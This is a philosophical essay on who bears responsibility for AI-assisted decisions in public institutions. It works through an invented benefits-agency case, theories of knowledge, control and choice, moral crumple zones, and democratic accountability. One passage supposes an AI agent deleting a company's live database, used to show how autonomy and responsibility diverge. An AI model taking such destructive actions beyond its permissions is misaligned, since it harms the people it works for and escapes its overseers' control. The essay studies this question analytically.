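# Human responsibility for AI-assisted decisions and the responsible agent in democratic institutions

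## What it takes for a person to be responsible

Governments, hospitals, courts and companies now make many decisions with the help of AI systems. The system supplies a recommendation, a score or a draft, and a person or an organisation acts on it or lets it stand. When such a decision harms someone, law and public debate usually start from the assumption that an identifiable person has to answer for it. Blaming that person is fair only if, roughly, she knew enough about what she was doing, controlled it, and had a real choice. Philosophers worked out most of these conditions long before computers existed, and they still disagree about how to state each one.

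An invented case illustrates the conditions. An officer in a benefits agency has six minutes for each file. She opens the file of a family with two children, and the screen shows a high fraud-risk score and a recommendation to stop the payments. She approves the recommendation. The score is wrong, and the family is entitled to every payment. Whether she deserves blame depends on facts the story leaves out, such as how often the scores are wrong, whether she knows this, what else is in the file, and what happens to officers who refuse.

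### Kinds of responsibility

In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish several senses of "responsible". Karin Boxer analyzes each sense in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, and a storm can be responsible in this causal sense. The doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts found him legally responsible, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

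Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt this scheme to AI systems. They assume sanity, which Hart called capacity-responsibility, and work with causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Causal responsibility is the easiest of these to establish. On the test they favour, something is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to bring the outcome about. The officer's approval meets this test, but so do the bad data behind the score, the manager's six-minute limit and the agency's purchase of the software, so identifying the causes is not enough to determine who is to blame.

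The officer's role responsibility is to decide whether families qualify for payments. Porter and colleagues think that such a duty should be clear, suited to its setting, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Her job may not meet the last two conditions. It may be impossible to check each file properly and finish ten an hour, in which case some of the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

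Legal responsibility varies with the jurisdiction. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires that the officer owed the family a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the duty's scope. The law can also make an employer pay for an employee's wrong, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for reasons because of what one did or failed to do. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, traces it to the ability to explain oneself. A responsible being can offer a justification (there was good enough reason to do it) or an excuse (there was not, but there was good enough reason to be so frightened or confused). The explanation need not succeed. An officer who says that the manual described the score as reliable may be making a poor excuse, but only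 a responsible agent can make an excuse at all. If she says that a colleague fell against her and pushed her hand onto the key, she is describing how her body was moved rather than giving a reason for something she did.

Moral responsibility may come in several kinds. David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that a complete theory needs all three. According to a review of Shoemaker's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for others. If an officer approves because she thinks all such families are cheats, the decision is attributable to her because it expresses her own values. A second officer weighs the score against ten years of honest claims and gets the balance wrong. Her character may be decent, but she is answerable for her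 judgement. A third officer cannot be bothered to look. She is accountable to the family, who have grounds to resent her for treating them as not worth the trouble.

In government, "accountability" usually means that someone must explain and justify conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An official can be accountable in this sense for an honest mistake that gives nobody cause for resentment.

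Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, thinks that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. A person is responsible for whatever reflects her evaluative judgements, because those are the things it makes sense to ask her to justify. Accountability is just answerability in cases where she has broken an obligation to someone. Smith and Shoemaker disagree about unusual cases, such as a mother who cannot stop caring about her son although he is a serial killer. Shoemaker holds that the attachment reflects on her even though she has no reasons to give for it, while Smith doubts that she has none. The officer is answerable on both accounts, since it plainly makes sense to ask her why she stopped the payments. Smith's account also covers what people fail to notice, provided the oversight reflects what they take to be important. The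 officer might have missed a payslip because of what she takes to be important, or because she had ninety seconds left.

Coeckelbergh (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that responsibility is owed to someone as well as held by someone, and that the people a decision affects can demand reasons for it. An officer who knows only that the score was high may be answerable to this family but unable to give them a proper answer, because the score alone gives them almost nothing to examine or dispute.

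### The knowledge condition

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, reserves praise and blame for voluntary acts, and counts an act as involuntary if it comes from compulsion or ignorance. He pardons only ignorance of particulars, the facts of the case at hand, and not ignorance of how one ought to behave. If a clerk mistyped the family's income and the officer has no idea, she is ignorant of a particular. If she sees nothing wrong with cutting off a family on a guess, she is ignorant of how she ought to behave and can be blamed.

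Aristotle also separates acting because of ignorance from acting in ignorance. A drunk acts in ignorance, since he does not know what he is doing, but the drink explains his act. An officer who approves files while watching football on her phone is in much the same position. If someone acts because of ignorance and does not regret it afterwards, Aristotle calls the act neither voluntary nor involuntary.

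Modern writers ask more precisely what a person must be aware of to be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four candidates: what she is doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences may be, and that she could do something else. The officer knows that she is stopping a family's payments and that the family may miss the rent without them. She does not know that the family qualifies, which is what makes her approval wrong.

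But she may know she is taking a chance. Suppose the agency has told its staff that one in five flagged families has done nothing wrong. According to the encyclopedia, Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be blameworthy for going ahead, because uncertainty about possible harm is a reason for restraint. An officer who knows the agency's figure therefore has a reason to open the file. If the agency had instead told her one in ten thousand, and she had no reason to doubt it, the family would suffer the same loss, but her approval would look reasonable and the blame would shift towards whoever supplied the number.

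An official may also use a tool without knowing exactly how it works. Judges in several American states have consulted risk scores when sentencing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a 2016 investigation which showed that these judges did not fully understand how one such tool calculated its results, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. A judge in that position knows that information is missing, and so has a weaker excuse than someone with no reason to suspect a problem. The excuse may still be a good one if nobody will supply the information.

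Ignorance can be the person's own fault. Perhaps the agency ran a training session on the error rate and the officer skipped it to get home early. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains what philosophers call tracing, the idea that a person who fails one of the conditions when she acts can still be responsible derivatively if she met them at some suitable earlier time. The officer can therefore be responsible for an approval she gave without knowing the error rate, because she knew what she was doing when she skipped the training.

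This leads to a regress. By the same reasoning, she was blameworthy for skipping the session only if she realised at the time that it was wrong and what might come of it. If she did not, she is blameworthy only if a still earlier fault led to that ignorance, and so on back. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen accept the conclusion that the chain must end in something the person did while consciously believing it to be wrong, all things considered. Few chains seem to end there, so on their view much ordinary blame for wrongs done in ignorance is unwarranted.

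Most philosophers conclude that one of the premises is too strong. The trouble may lie in how much foresight tracing requires. Manuel Vargas argued that in many apparently easy cases the person did not meet the knowledge condition at the earlier time either. Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that a closer look at the condition makes the problem much smaller. Much depends on how specific the foresight has to be. Anyone who skips a training session can foresee that some claimant may suffer, even though nobody foresees the ruin of one particular family. For people in public jobs, that general foresight is surely enough, since the training is meant to prevent such harm.

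Other philosophers do not require that the person noticed her own fault. William FitzPatrick counts ignorance as culpable when it comes from vices like laziness or incuriosity and one could reasonably have expected the person to do better. Hart took a similar view in a passage that *Responsibility without Consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) quotes. He held that people blame one another a hundred times a day for "not stopping to think", and that they are wrong to do so only when the person could not have stopped to think.

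Hart's version suits the officer's case well because it takes her time limit into account. Suppose a payslip in the file refutes the score. If it was on the first page, she could have stopped to think, and her ignorance is her own doing. If finding it takes twenty minutes, she could not have found it in the six she had, and whoever set the limit is more likely to have made any culpable choice.

### The control condition

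A person can cause a harm without controlling it. Gardner describes a man who is hit by someone and knocks over a third person as he falls. He is a rational agent, but he plays the same part in the event as a falling wardrobe would, unless he could have done something on the way down, such as shout a warning. The officer would be in nearly the same position if the system automatically approved every file when the six minutes ran out. If she had a button that paused the clock, she would again have something to explain.

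The best-known modern account of control is in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The book argues that responsibility requires "guidance control", which it defines in terms of the mechanism, or process, that actually produced the act, such as deliberation, habit, hypnosis or a seizure. The mechanism must be the agent's own, meaning that she has come to see herself as the source of what she does through it and as a fair target for other people's reactions. It must also respond to reasons. If the mechanism stayed the same but the reasons varied, the agent should be able to recognise an intelligible range of reasons for acting otherwise, and she should act on one of them in at least one possible case.

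Suppose the officer's screen had also shown, in red, that a court had confirmed the family's claim last week. If she would then have refused, her way of deciding responds to reasons, and she had guidance control over the approval she actually gave. But if she has agreed with the score every day for eight months and now presses the key before the page has loaded, nothing in the file would have made a difference.

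Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not clearly excuse this second officer for lacking control, because the verdict depends on how her mechanism is described. It is unresponsive if described as a reflex of the hand, but responsive if described as her method of getting through the afternoon, which she would soon change if warned that managers were auditing approvals. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for choosing between such descriptions. They can again trace her responsibility to an earlier time, when she was still reading files and let the habit form. How much blame that leaves with her depends on whether the habit was for her own convenience or was the only way to meet the target.

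### The choice condition

Aristotle's clear example of compulsion, in the third book of the *Ethics*, is a man carried off by a whirlwind. Acts done under threat are harder to classify. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm chooses to do it, but Aristotle calls the act mixed because nobody would do it in fair weather.

There is a reason to treat freedom from coercion as separate from control, although many writers, including Porter and colleagues, treat it as part of control. A cashier who hands the money to a gunman is in full command of herself, and her mechanism is responding to reasons as it should. But she has no alternative that anyone could reasonably expect her to take.

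Officials are rarely threatened with violence, but refusing a recommendation can have consequences for them that range from minor to severe. If refusing means filling in one more form, the officer has a real alternative and a weak excuse for approving. A formal warning gives her a stronger excuse. If her manager has already dismissed two colleagues for refusing, and she has children to support, blaming her for the approval begins to look like a demand for heroism. The point at which blame becomes unfair also depends on what the family stands to lose, since preventing an eviction calls for more sacrifice than preventing a delayed payment. If she can press a key to send the file to a colleague with more time, she doesn't need courage to avoid approving it herself.

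In 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample, still disputed, to the view that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can make him decide to do it, but will step in only if Jones shows signs of deciding otherwise. Jones, who knows nothing of this, decides on the act for his own reasons, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible as he would be if Black did not exist. Frankfurt concluded that the lack of an alternative excuses a person only if he acted because of it.

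Philosophers who think responsibility requires alternatives, such as Robert Kane and David Widerker, reply that if the early sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the example assumes determinism, which is part of what is in dispute. If the sign does not guarantee his decision, they argue, Jones could have decided otherwise. The encyclopedia's survey of the knowledge condition describes a similar dispute about belief. Neil Levy thinks a responsible person must at least believe that she has alternatives, while Carolina Sartorio thinks a person can be blameworthy even if she knows that she has none, as long as that belief does not interfere with her deliberation.

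Frankfurt's conclusion helps with the officer's case whatever one thinks of the Jones example. Suppose a software fault has disabled the "refuse" key, so the payments stop whichever key she presses. If she does not know this and approves because she dislikes the family, she is to blame for her decision, although the family would have lost the money anyway. If she knows the key does not work and approves only for that reason, she has an excuse for approving, but she may still have to explain why she told nobody about the fault.

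### Pettit's version

Philip Pettit's "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) sets out three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible, and many writers on organisations and machines have since borrowed its formulation. The agent must face a choice that matters, between options that are better and worse or right and wrong. The agent must be able to judge the value of those options, which takes understanding and access to the evidence. And the agent must have the control needed to act on that judgement.

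Pettit's conditions closely match the older list. Judging corresponds to knowledge, and acting on the judgement corresponds to control. Choice fits least well, because Pettit asks whether the options differ in value, whereas the traditional question about coercion is whether a person could reasonably take the better one. With the dead key, the officer's two options hardly differ in what they do for the family. Under threat of dismissal, they differ a great deal, but she risks her job if she takes the better one.

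An officer may know every fact on the screen and still be unable to judge, if the screen shows a score of 87 and nothing about what went into it. Pettit's wording also makes this difference clear, while talk of "knowledge" can hide it. In a later lecture, *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, Pettit says that anyone who blames another person assumes that the other shares the relevant values, will understand the charge, and was able to live up to those values. A blamed person who accepts all three has no excuse. The officer might reasonably accept the first two and contest the third.

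### What "free" has to mean

Determinism raises an old worry about choice. If it is true, earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, so they settled the officer's approval before she was born. It might seem that nobody can blame her until somebody has refuted determinism.

P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that this gets the order wrong. Holding people responsible consists largely in what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, which respond to the good or ill will that people show one another. If someone acted in ignorance or was pushed, resentment is out of place on that occasion. If the person is a small child or seriously deranged, others take up what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat the person as someone to manage or cure. Strawson wrote that one may negotiate with such a person, but "you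 cannot reason with him."

Determinism provides neither an excuse nor an exemption, because it does not imply that everyone is always ignorant, pushed or deranged. Strawson adds that people could not really give up the reactive attitudes altogether, and that determinism would not make it rational to try. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020) notes that readers often reduce his argument to the psychological claim that people could not give these attitudes up. That version is fairly weak, since people might be unable to shed a mistaken attitude. The point about excuses does not depend on it. In the sense that matters for blaming the officer, "free" means that none of the ordinary excuses and exemptions applies to her, and one can find that out by looking at her office. Sceptics about free will still deny that anyone deserves blame.

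Fischer and Ravizza pointed out a problem with Strawson's approach, and Shoemaker (2017) discusses it. If responsibility rests on the practice of holding people responsible, it is hard to say that such a practice is mistaken. Yet a society that did not hold women responsible for anything, or that blamed people with profound intellectual disabilities as it blames everyone else, would be making a mistake. Similarly, if the newspapers print the officer's name and a whole town gets angry at her, the town is holding her responsible, but its anger doesn't show that she could have found the payslip in six minutes.

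## The case for keeping responsibility with identifiable people

Philosophers, computer scientists, a pope and many politicians have argued that people must stay responsible for AI-assisted decisions, and that it must be possible to find out which people. They start from different places, but most of what they say fits into one argument:

1. Only a responsible agent, a being that can understand reasons, act on them and answer to others, can answer for a decision.
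2. Present AI systems are not responsible agents.
3. Delegating a task to an AI system does not transfer responsibility for it.
4. So responsibility stays with people, and institutions must make clear which people.

If all three premises are true, they show only that the software is not responsible for stopping the payments in the benefits case. The conclusion also claims that a person is responsible and that the family should be able to learn that person's name, and both claims need separate support.

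### Answering for a decision

The opening premise is nearly true by definition in morality. A storm can sink a ship, but nobody expects it to answer for doing so. The premise is less obvious in law, because we can imagine a machine with a bank account that pays for the damage it does.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson grants that a machine with property could in some sense compensate its victims. But she thinks that the main purpose of law is to dissuade people from doing wrong, and that no penalty a court could impose would matter to an AI system. A programmer can easily make a machine print "Don't put me in jail!", but nobody can program into it the aversion that most people have to losing their standing and several years of a short life.

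Bryson imagines fitting a robot with a camera, a timer and a bomb that explodes if the camera sees nobody for ten minutes. The robot might behave exactly as it did without the bomb, and even if it planned around the bomb, it would feel no fear. It may still look more averse to solitude than any human, since people can easily spend ten minutes alone. Companies are different, she argues, because real people control them and suffer when the company does wrong. A company without such people is a shell company, and an AI system held accountable in its own right would be "the ultimate shell company".

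Developers can correct an AI system's behaviour without the threat of punishment by retraining it after an error, perhaps more reliably than a court can reform an offender. But someone must have a reason to retrain it, and a fine gives a reason only to someone who minds paying. Bryson's point about deterrence therefore holds, whether or not AI systems should have legal personhood for other purposes.

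### Whether AI systems are responsible agents

The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin has defended the second premise under the name of digital humanism. Staudacher explains in *Digital humanism* that the view's central idea is human authorship, meaning that people author their own lives, and that reason, freedom and responsibility are aspects of that authorship. Reason is the ability to weigh what speaks for and against an action, a belief or an attitude. Freedom is the possibility of following the reasons one has judged to be better. Responsibility also requires the ability to question goals set by others. The benefits officer can ask whether cutting fraud is worth the harm it does to honest families. On Staudacher's account, the scoring system can pursue the goal very efficiently but cannot question it.

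Digital humanists reject the "e-person", a machine that society treats as an accountable actor. In an interview for *Digital Humanism*, published by the Bavarian research institute bidt, Nida-Rümelin said that only humans bear responsibility: "We do not create persons; machines are our tools."

Some of the supporting arguments are weak. Staudacher argues that machines cannot decide anything because the outcome of a real decision is not known beforehand, whereas programming or training has already fixed an algorithm's rules. But fixed rules do not make the result known. Nobody at the agency knows a family's score until the system has run. He may mean that the rules settle the outcome whether or not anyone knows it. In that case, determinism would equally show that the officer never decides anything, and Strawson gave good reasons for not resting responsibility on determinism. Nida-Rümelin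 also called ChatGPT a "plagiarism machine" in the 2023 interview. That poorly describes the AI agents of 2026, which pursue goals through many steps without approval at each one.

Responsiveness to reasons no longer clearly separates people from AI systems either. If someone adds a court ruling to the family's file, a current language model can change its recommendation and fluently justify the change. Fischer and Ravizza also required that an agent see herself as a fair target for other people's reactions. It is hard to test whether any AI system sees itself this way or only has the vocabulary for it.

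Defenders of the premise that only humans can be responsible differ in how strongly they hold it. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no moral conscience, do not know from within what responsibility means, and do not bear responsibility for consequences. Staudacher does not rule out that AI in the distant future might have reason and freedom much as people do. Coeckelbergh assumes the premise and leaves open whether the nature of machines or social convention explains it.

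Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's live database. It acted autonomously in the engineers' sense, but its ability to delete the database also depended on the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

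Bryson argues that societies decide where to place responsibility, and that they should place it where it helps to keep order. In her view, no finding of biology or computer science marks a point where human responsibility has to end. An AI system is an artefact, and even if it learns from data, people choose the data, the learning method and when the system is good enough to release. One might object that parents also create children deliberately, yet are not held responsible for crimes those children commit as adults. Bryson replies that parents do not choose their children's basic dispositions, which humans largely share with other primates, whereas designers do choose what they build.

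This reply is weaker than it was in 2019. Leo XIV describes current systems as more "cultivated" than "built", since developers set up a framework in which the intelligence grows and do not design every detail. Still, people can reasonably ask a company to defend its choice to release something it does not fully understand. But if a future system did meet every condition for responsibility, Bryson's policy of always holding its makers to account would need a better defence than that the system is an artefact.

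### What delegation leaves behind

The third premise, about delegation, would be false as a rule about people. When a manager gives a file to a trained officer, some responsibility moves to the officer because she is able to take it on. She is responsible for reading the file, while the manager remains responsible for choosing and supervising her. Coeckelbergh holds that an AI system cannot take on responsibility, so the humans who develop and use it remain responsible for what it does. The premise about delegation therefore depends on the premise about agency and adds little independent support.

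It is also unclear how much responsibility remains. The head of the agency who allows the system to stop payments unattended has made a decision, usually with advice and plenty of time, and she can be asked to justify it. Bryson wants the law to go further and fine or jail whoever chose to let a system operate autonomously if it breaks the law. This rule would give people a strong motive to take care, but a person liable under it may not be to blame. The agency head may have tested the system thoroughly and still missed an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. She would owe the family an explanation even if she had done nothing wrong. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps think that such harms can leave nobody to blame.

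Some automated systems act too fast for a person to make the decision. Coeckelbergh's examples are high-frequency trading and automated anti-missile systems. He asks whether society should use such systems, since people can only ask "Why?" when it is too late to intervene. He does not insist that some trader or soldier must be responsible anyway.

### Why the person should be identifiable

Even if some people are responsible for the benefits decision, the family may have trouble finding them, because so many people contributed, from the analysts who selected the data to the officer who pressed the key. Writers on technology call this the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds "many things", because a fault may lie in a sensor, a database or the connection between two programs, each of which has had its own makers and maintainers. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi propose distributing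 responsibility among everyone who contributed. Coeckelbergh finds this sensible but incomplete. It leaves open how to divide the responsibility, and some of the parties have an interest in misdescribing what they did.

Bryson is more optimistic, because software makes it easy to keep records. Auditors check whether a company's employees followed proper procedures without studying their brains, and she thinks the same approach works for AI. Developers can record who chose the training data, which tests they ran and who approved the release, and the law could treat a failure to keep such records as negligence. Leo XIV worries more about opacity, which he thinks makes it harder to assign responsibility and correct errors. He wants responsibility to be defined at every stage, from those who design a system to those who rely on it for particular decisions. He defines accountability as being able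 to identify who must justify decisions, monitor them and repair the harm.

With good records, the family could find out who approved a system with a known error rate, but they might not learn why it gave them a score of 87, which is what they want to know. Coeckelbergh claims that responsibility is owed to the affected person, and that the purpose of making AI explainable is to help one human being give reasons to another. The officer must therefore be able to pick out what matters to the person in front of her, which takes a sufficiently transparent system and enough training and willingness to imagine what the family might ask. She doesn't need the complete causal history of the score, which nobody demands of human decisions either. Coeckelbergh also suggests asking the people affected what sort of explanation they need.

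A family that only wants an error corrected might do just as well with an accurate explanation written by a machine. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka gives a reason for wanting a person even when there is no error. She discusses grave decisions by people such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to the person concerned. Suppose an AI system always reached the same sentence as an expert judge. Susienka thinks the defendant would still lose something if the system decided, because nobody would have considered what the sentence means for this defendant's life and taken it on as their own judgement. She calls doing so "bearing the moral weight". Without it, the defendant does not get what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as moral agents.

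Susienka also argues that handing a decision over affects the person who does it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence, and feels how harsh it is, has more occasion to doubt the law that requires it than a judge who reads out a result. She expects the habit of deferring to weaken citizens' sense that they are responsible for their society's rules.

She anticipates the objection that AI systems are becoming agents. She concedes that many already are, in the sense that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she sees no reason to expect self-reflection or recognition from them. Even if a machine could bear responsibility, she adds, people would have to ask whether they should pass their duties to something that does not have the same relationships with others.

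Susienka overstates her point when she claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. If one in five flagged families has done nothing wrong, that is relevant to the officer's judgment of this one. The better complaint is that the agency treats the family as a sample of a type without reading the evidence about the family itself in the file. A harder problem is that her main argument assumes that humans and machines reach equally good conclusions. If judges got one sentence in ten badly wrong and the software one in a hundred, many defendants would choose the software. Susienka shows that something would be lost, but not how many wrong sentences it would be worth accepting to keep it. She argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to determine which. But a human decision does not guarantee recognition, since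 an officer who presses the key before the page has loaded gives the family none.

In his encyclical, Leo XIV adds a political reason that needs no religious premise. When an algorithm in practice selects who is worthy of a benefit or a job and nobody bears responsibility for the judgement, he writes, "political responsibility is also lost". The people who designed and bought the system chose what to measure and what to ignore, but the result looks neutral and is hard to object to. An applicant will have more trouble arguing with a number than with a minister who says openly that families like hers deserve less.

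The demand has wide political support. In March 2026, the signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) also listed the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

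However, control and responsibility are different demands. Burnham's four proposed guardrails cover the ability to notice failures and step in, openness about risks, independent checks, and beneficial use, but they do not establish who must answer to a family that has lost its income. The declaration calls for control and responsibility under separate headings. Under responsibility, it states that AI must not become a liability shield and that people should be able to find out who is responsible after a harm. A minister might be able to switch a system off even though nobody has the power to question her about it, and a clerk might have to answer for a system she can hardly influence.

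### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has studied people in the clerk's position. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The operator is like the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that a crumple zone protects the driver and the operator protects the technology.

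One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But they decided wrongly because they had wrong information from displays that other people had designed. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but chose to keep the reactor running.

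Elish opens her article with a more recent death. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the car detected Herzberg but neither stopped nor alerted Vasquez. Uber quickly reached a settlement with the family, but Vasquez's case lasted more than five years. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

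Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat. Authorities said she was streaming a show on her phone, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. Motor Authority reported that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes, considered her failure to monitor the road the main cause. She knew her job was to watch, and by the authorities' account she chose not to, so it seems fair to blame her for that.

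It is less clear that Vasquez should carry most of the blame. She had no control over the system, which detected a pedestrian but gave no warning. Coeckelbergh names several other candidates for responsibility, including the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber and the state of Arizona as regulator. If Vasquez had been watching the road and had only a second or two to realize that the car would not brake, the same charge would have been much harder to defend, even though she would have been just as easy to identify.

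Human supervisors in public offices face the same danger. Susienka quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung warns that people who oversee AI systems may be reluctant to intervene, and may become "largely totemic humans" who take the blame. Susienka doubts that people with the power to override a system would often do so, given the pressure to conform and the savings that institutions expect.

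Those who want identifiable people to answer for decisions can accept all of this. The objection applies to institutions that name whoever was closest to the decision, and their argument doesn't require that. Naming a person is fair only if the institution has given her the knowledge, control and choice that responsibility requires. If the agency tells the benefits officer how reliable the score is, gives her time to check it and lets her reject it without penalty, she can fairly answer for her approval. If it does not, the manager who set the six-minute limit, or the official who put the system into use, probably had more knowledge and freedom than she did, and the letter to the family should carry that person's name. Bryson's rule has a similar effect, since it identifies whoever chose to let the system run.

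Providing these conditions costs money. An agency that buys software to process ten files an hour loses much of the saving if an officer needs twenty minutes to check each score. It may decide it cannot pay for that time, but then it should not tell the family that an officer reviewed their case.

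## Why democratic institutions need people who answer for decisions

When the benefits officer stops a family's payments, she uses power that other people have delegated to her. In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect members of parliament, who pass the benefits law and keep a prime minister and cabinet in office. The cabinet puts one minister in charge of social security, and the minister leaves individual cases to civil servants. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Kaare Strøm, 2000) analyses parliamentary government as a chain of delegation like this one, in which each person or group authorises the next to act on its behalf. A 2003 book of the same title, which Strøm edited with Wolfgang Müller and Torbjörn Bergman, traces the four stages from voters to civil servants in 17 West European countries.

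Accountability runs in the opposite direction. The officer answers to her managers, the head of the agency to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters, who can replace them. The family never chose the officer, but this chain gives it a little power over her.

Accountability is often weak. Strøm counts ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among the disadvantages of parliamentary government, which he thinks is better at keeping unsuitable people out of office than at making sure that those in office do their work properly. An officer who stops reading files after eight months of plausible scores is an example of the second problem, even if she was an excellent choice when the agency hired her.

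People can also end up seeking answers from the wrong parliament. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain's health services. Scotland and Wales run their own, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules that apply to the AI systems used in them. A Scottish patient could therefore ask the Scottish Parliament about a failure that began with a decision in London.

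### When the only answer is that the system recommended it

In government, accountability usually means a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an auditor, according to Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The actor must explain and justify her conduct, and the forum can question and judge her and perhaps impose consequences. In *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies* (2018), a draft for the Council of Europe, Yeung adds that the forum needs standards to judge by.

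Suppose the family appeals to a tribunal, and the officer can say only that the system recommended stopping the payments. She has truthfully explained how the decision came about, but she has not justified it, because she cannot name anything about this family that counted against them. Nor can she say whether a corrected income figure would have changed the result. The tribunal can therefore judge whether she followed the procedure, but not whether her decision was reasonable. It may still be able to impose consequences, but it would then risk punishing her for a result she could not assess, as happens to the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

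Her superiors have the same trouble. If the head of the agency cannot explain the score to the minister, a member of parliament who asks about the family will learn no more than the tribunal did. The people who know more may work for a software company, which answers to its owners and has only a contract with the agency.

An official who says "the regulation required it" also passes the question on to someone else. That usually does no harm, because anyone can read the regulation and the politicians who made it can defend it. Officials could rely on a score in the same way if someone above them chose what it measures, knows how often it is wrong and has to defend it in public. The officer's answer leaves nobody accountable when no one above her can explain the decision.

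### Taking more care

There are at least three reasons to keep the chain intact, and they support different arrangements. The most practical is that people who expect to answer for their work have a motive to do it carefully. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that a civil service relies on this motive to keep many people, with their own interests and convictions, working towards the goals of the law. Software cannot replace this motive because, as Bryson argued about punishment, even if developers make an AI system respond to incentives, they or an attacker can just as easily remove the response.

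Schmitz and Bryson argue from theories of organisation rather than from experiments, and the incentive could backfire. If managers question officers only when they overrule the score, an officer who wants to avoid trouble will follow it. Expecting to answer for her decisions would then lead her to protect her own position and take less care over the family's case. The agency could reduce this problem by auditing approvals as well as refusals.

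Even when the incentive works, it is only a means of avoiding mistakes. If software made fewer mistakes alone than with an officer's review, this argument would give the agency no reason to have her check individual files, though it would still need someone with a motive to test the software and keep it accurate.

### Power that people can question

Even if the software never made a mistake, a claimant could still ask what entitles anyone to use it to decide about her income. She could ask the same of a hereditary ruler who ran the benefits office perfectly. Yeung writes that officials in a democracy are servants of the citizens, act on their behalf, and ultimately get their power from them, so they owe those citizens an account of how they use that power.

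Engin and colleagues turn this idea into four requirements for legitimate government. Identifiable people must bear responsibility for decisions, and others must be able to sanction or remove them. Their authority must be traceable to the people they represent. Citizens must consent to the arrangements, which means being able to understand and influence them. People must also be able to contest decisions through a process that ends with a human authority. An agency would not meet this last requirement by having one AI system review another, because however many systems it added, the family would still not reach anyone who could bear responsibility.

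The legitimacy argument depends on voters being able to remove someone at the top, and on a working route for questions to reach that person. It can therefore hold even though most officials are unelected and hard to dismiss, and few people vote on how the benefits agency handles its files.

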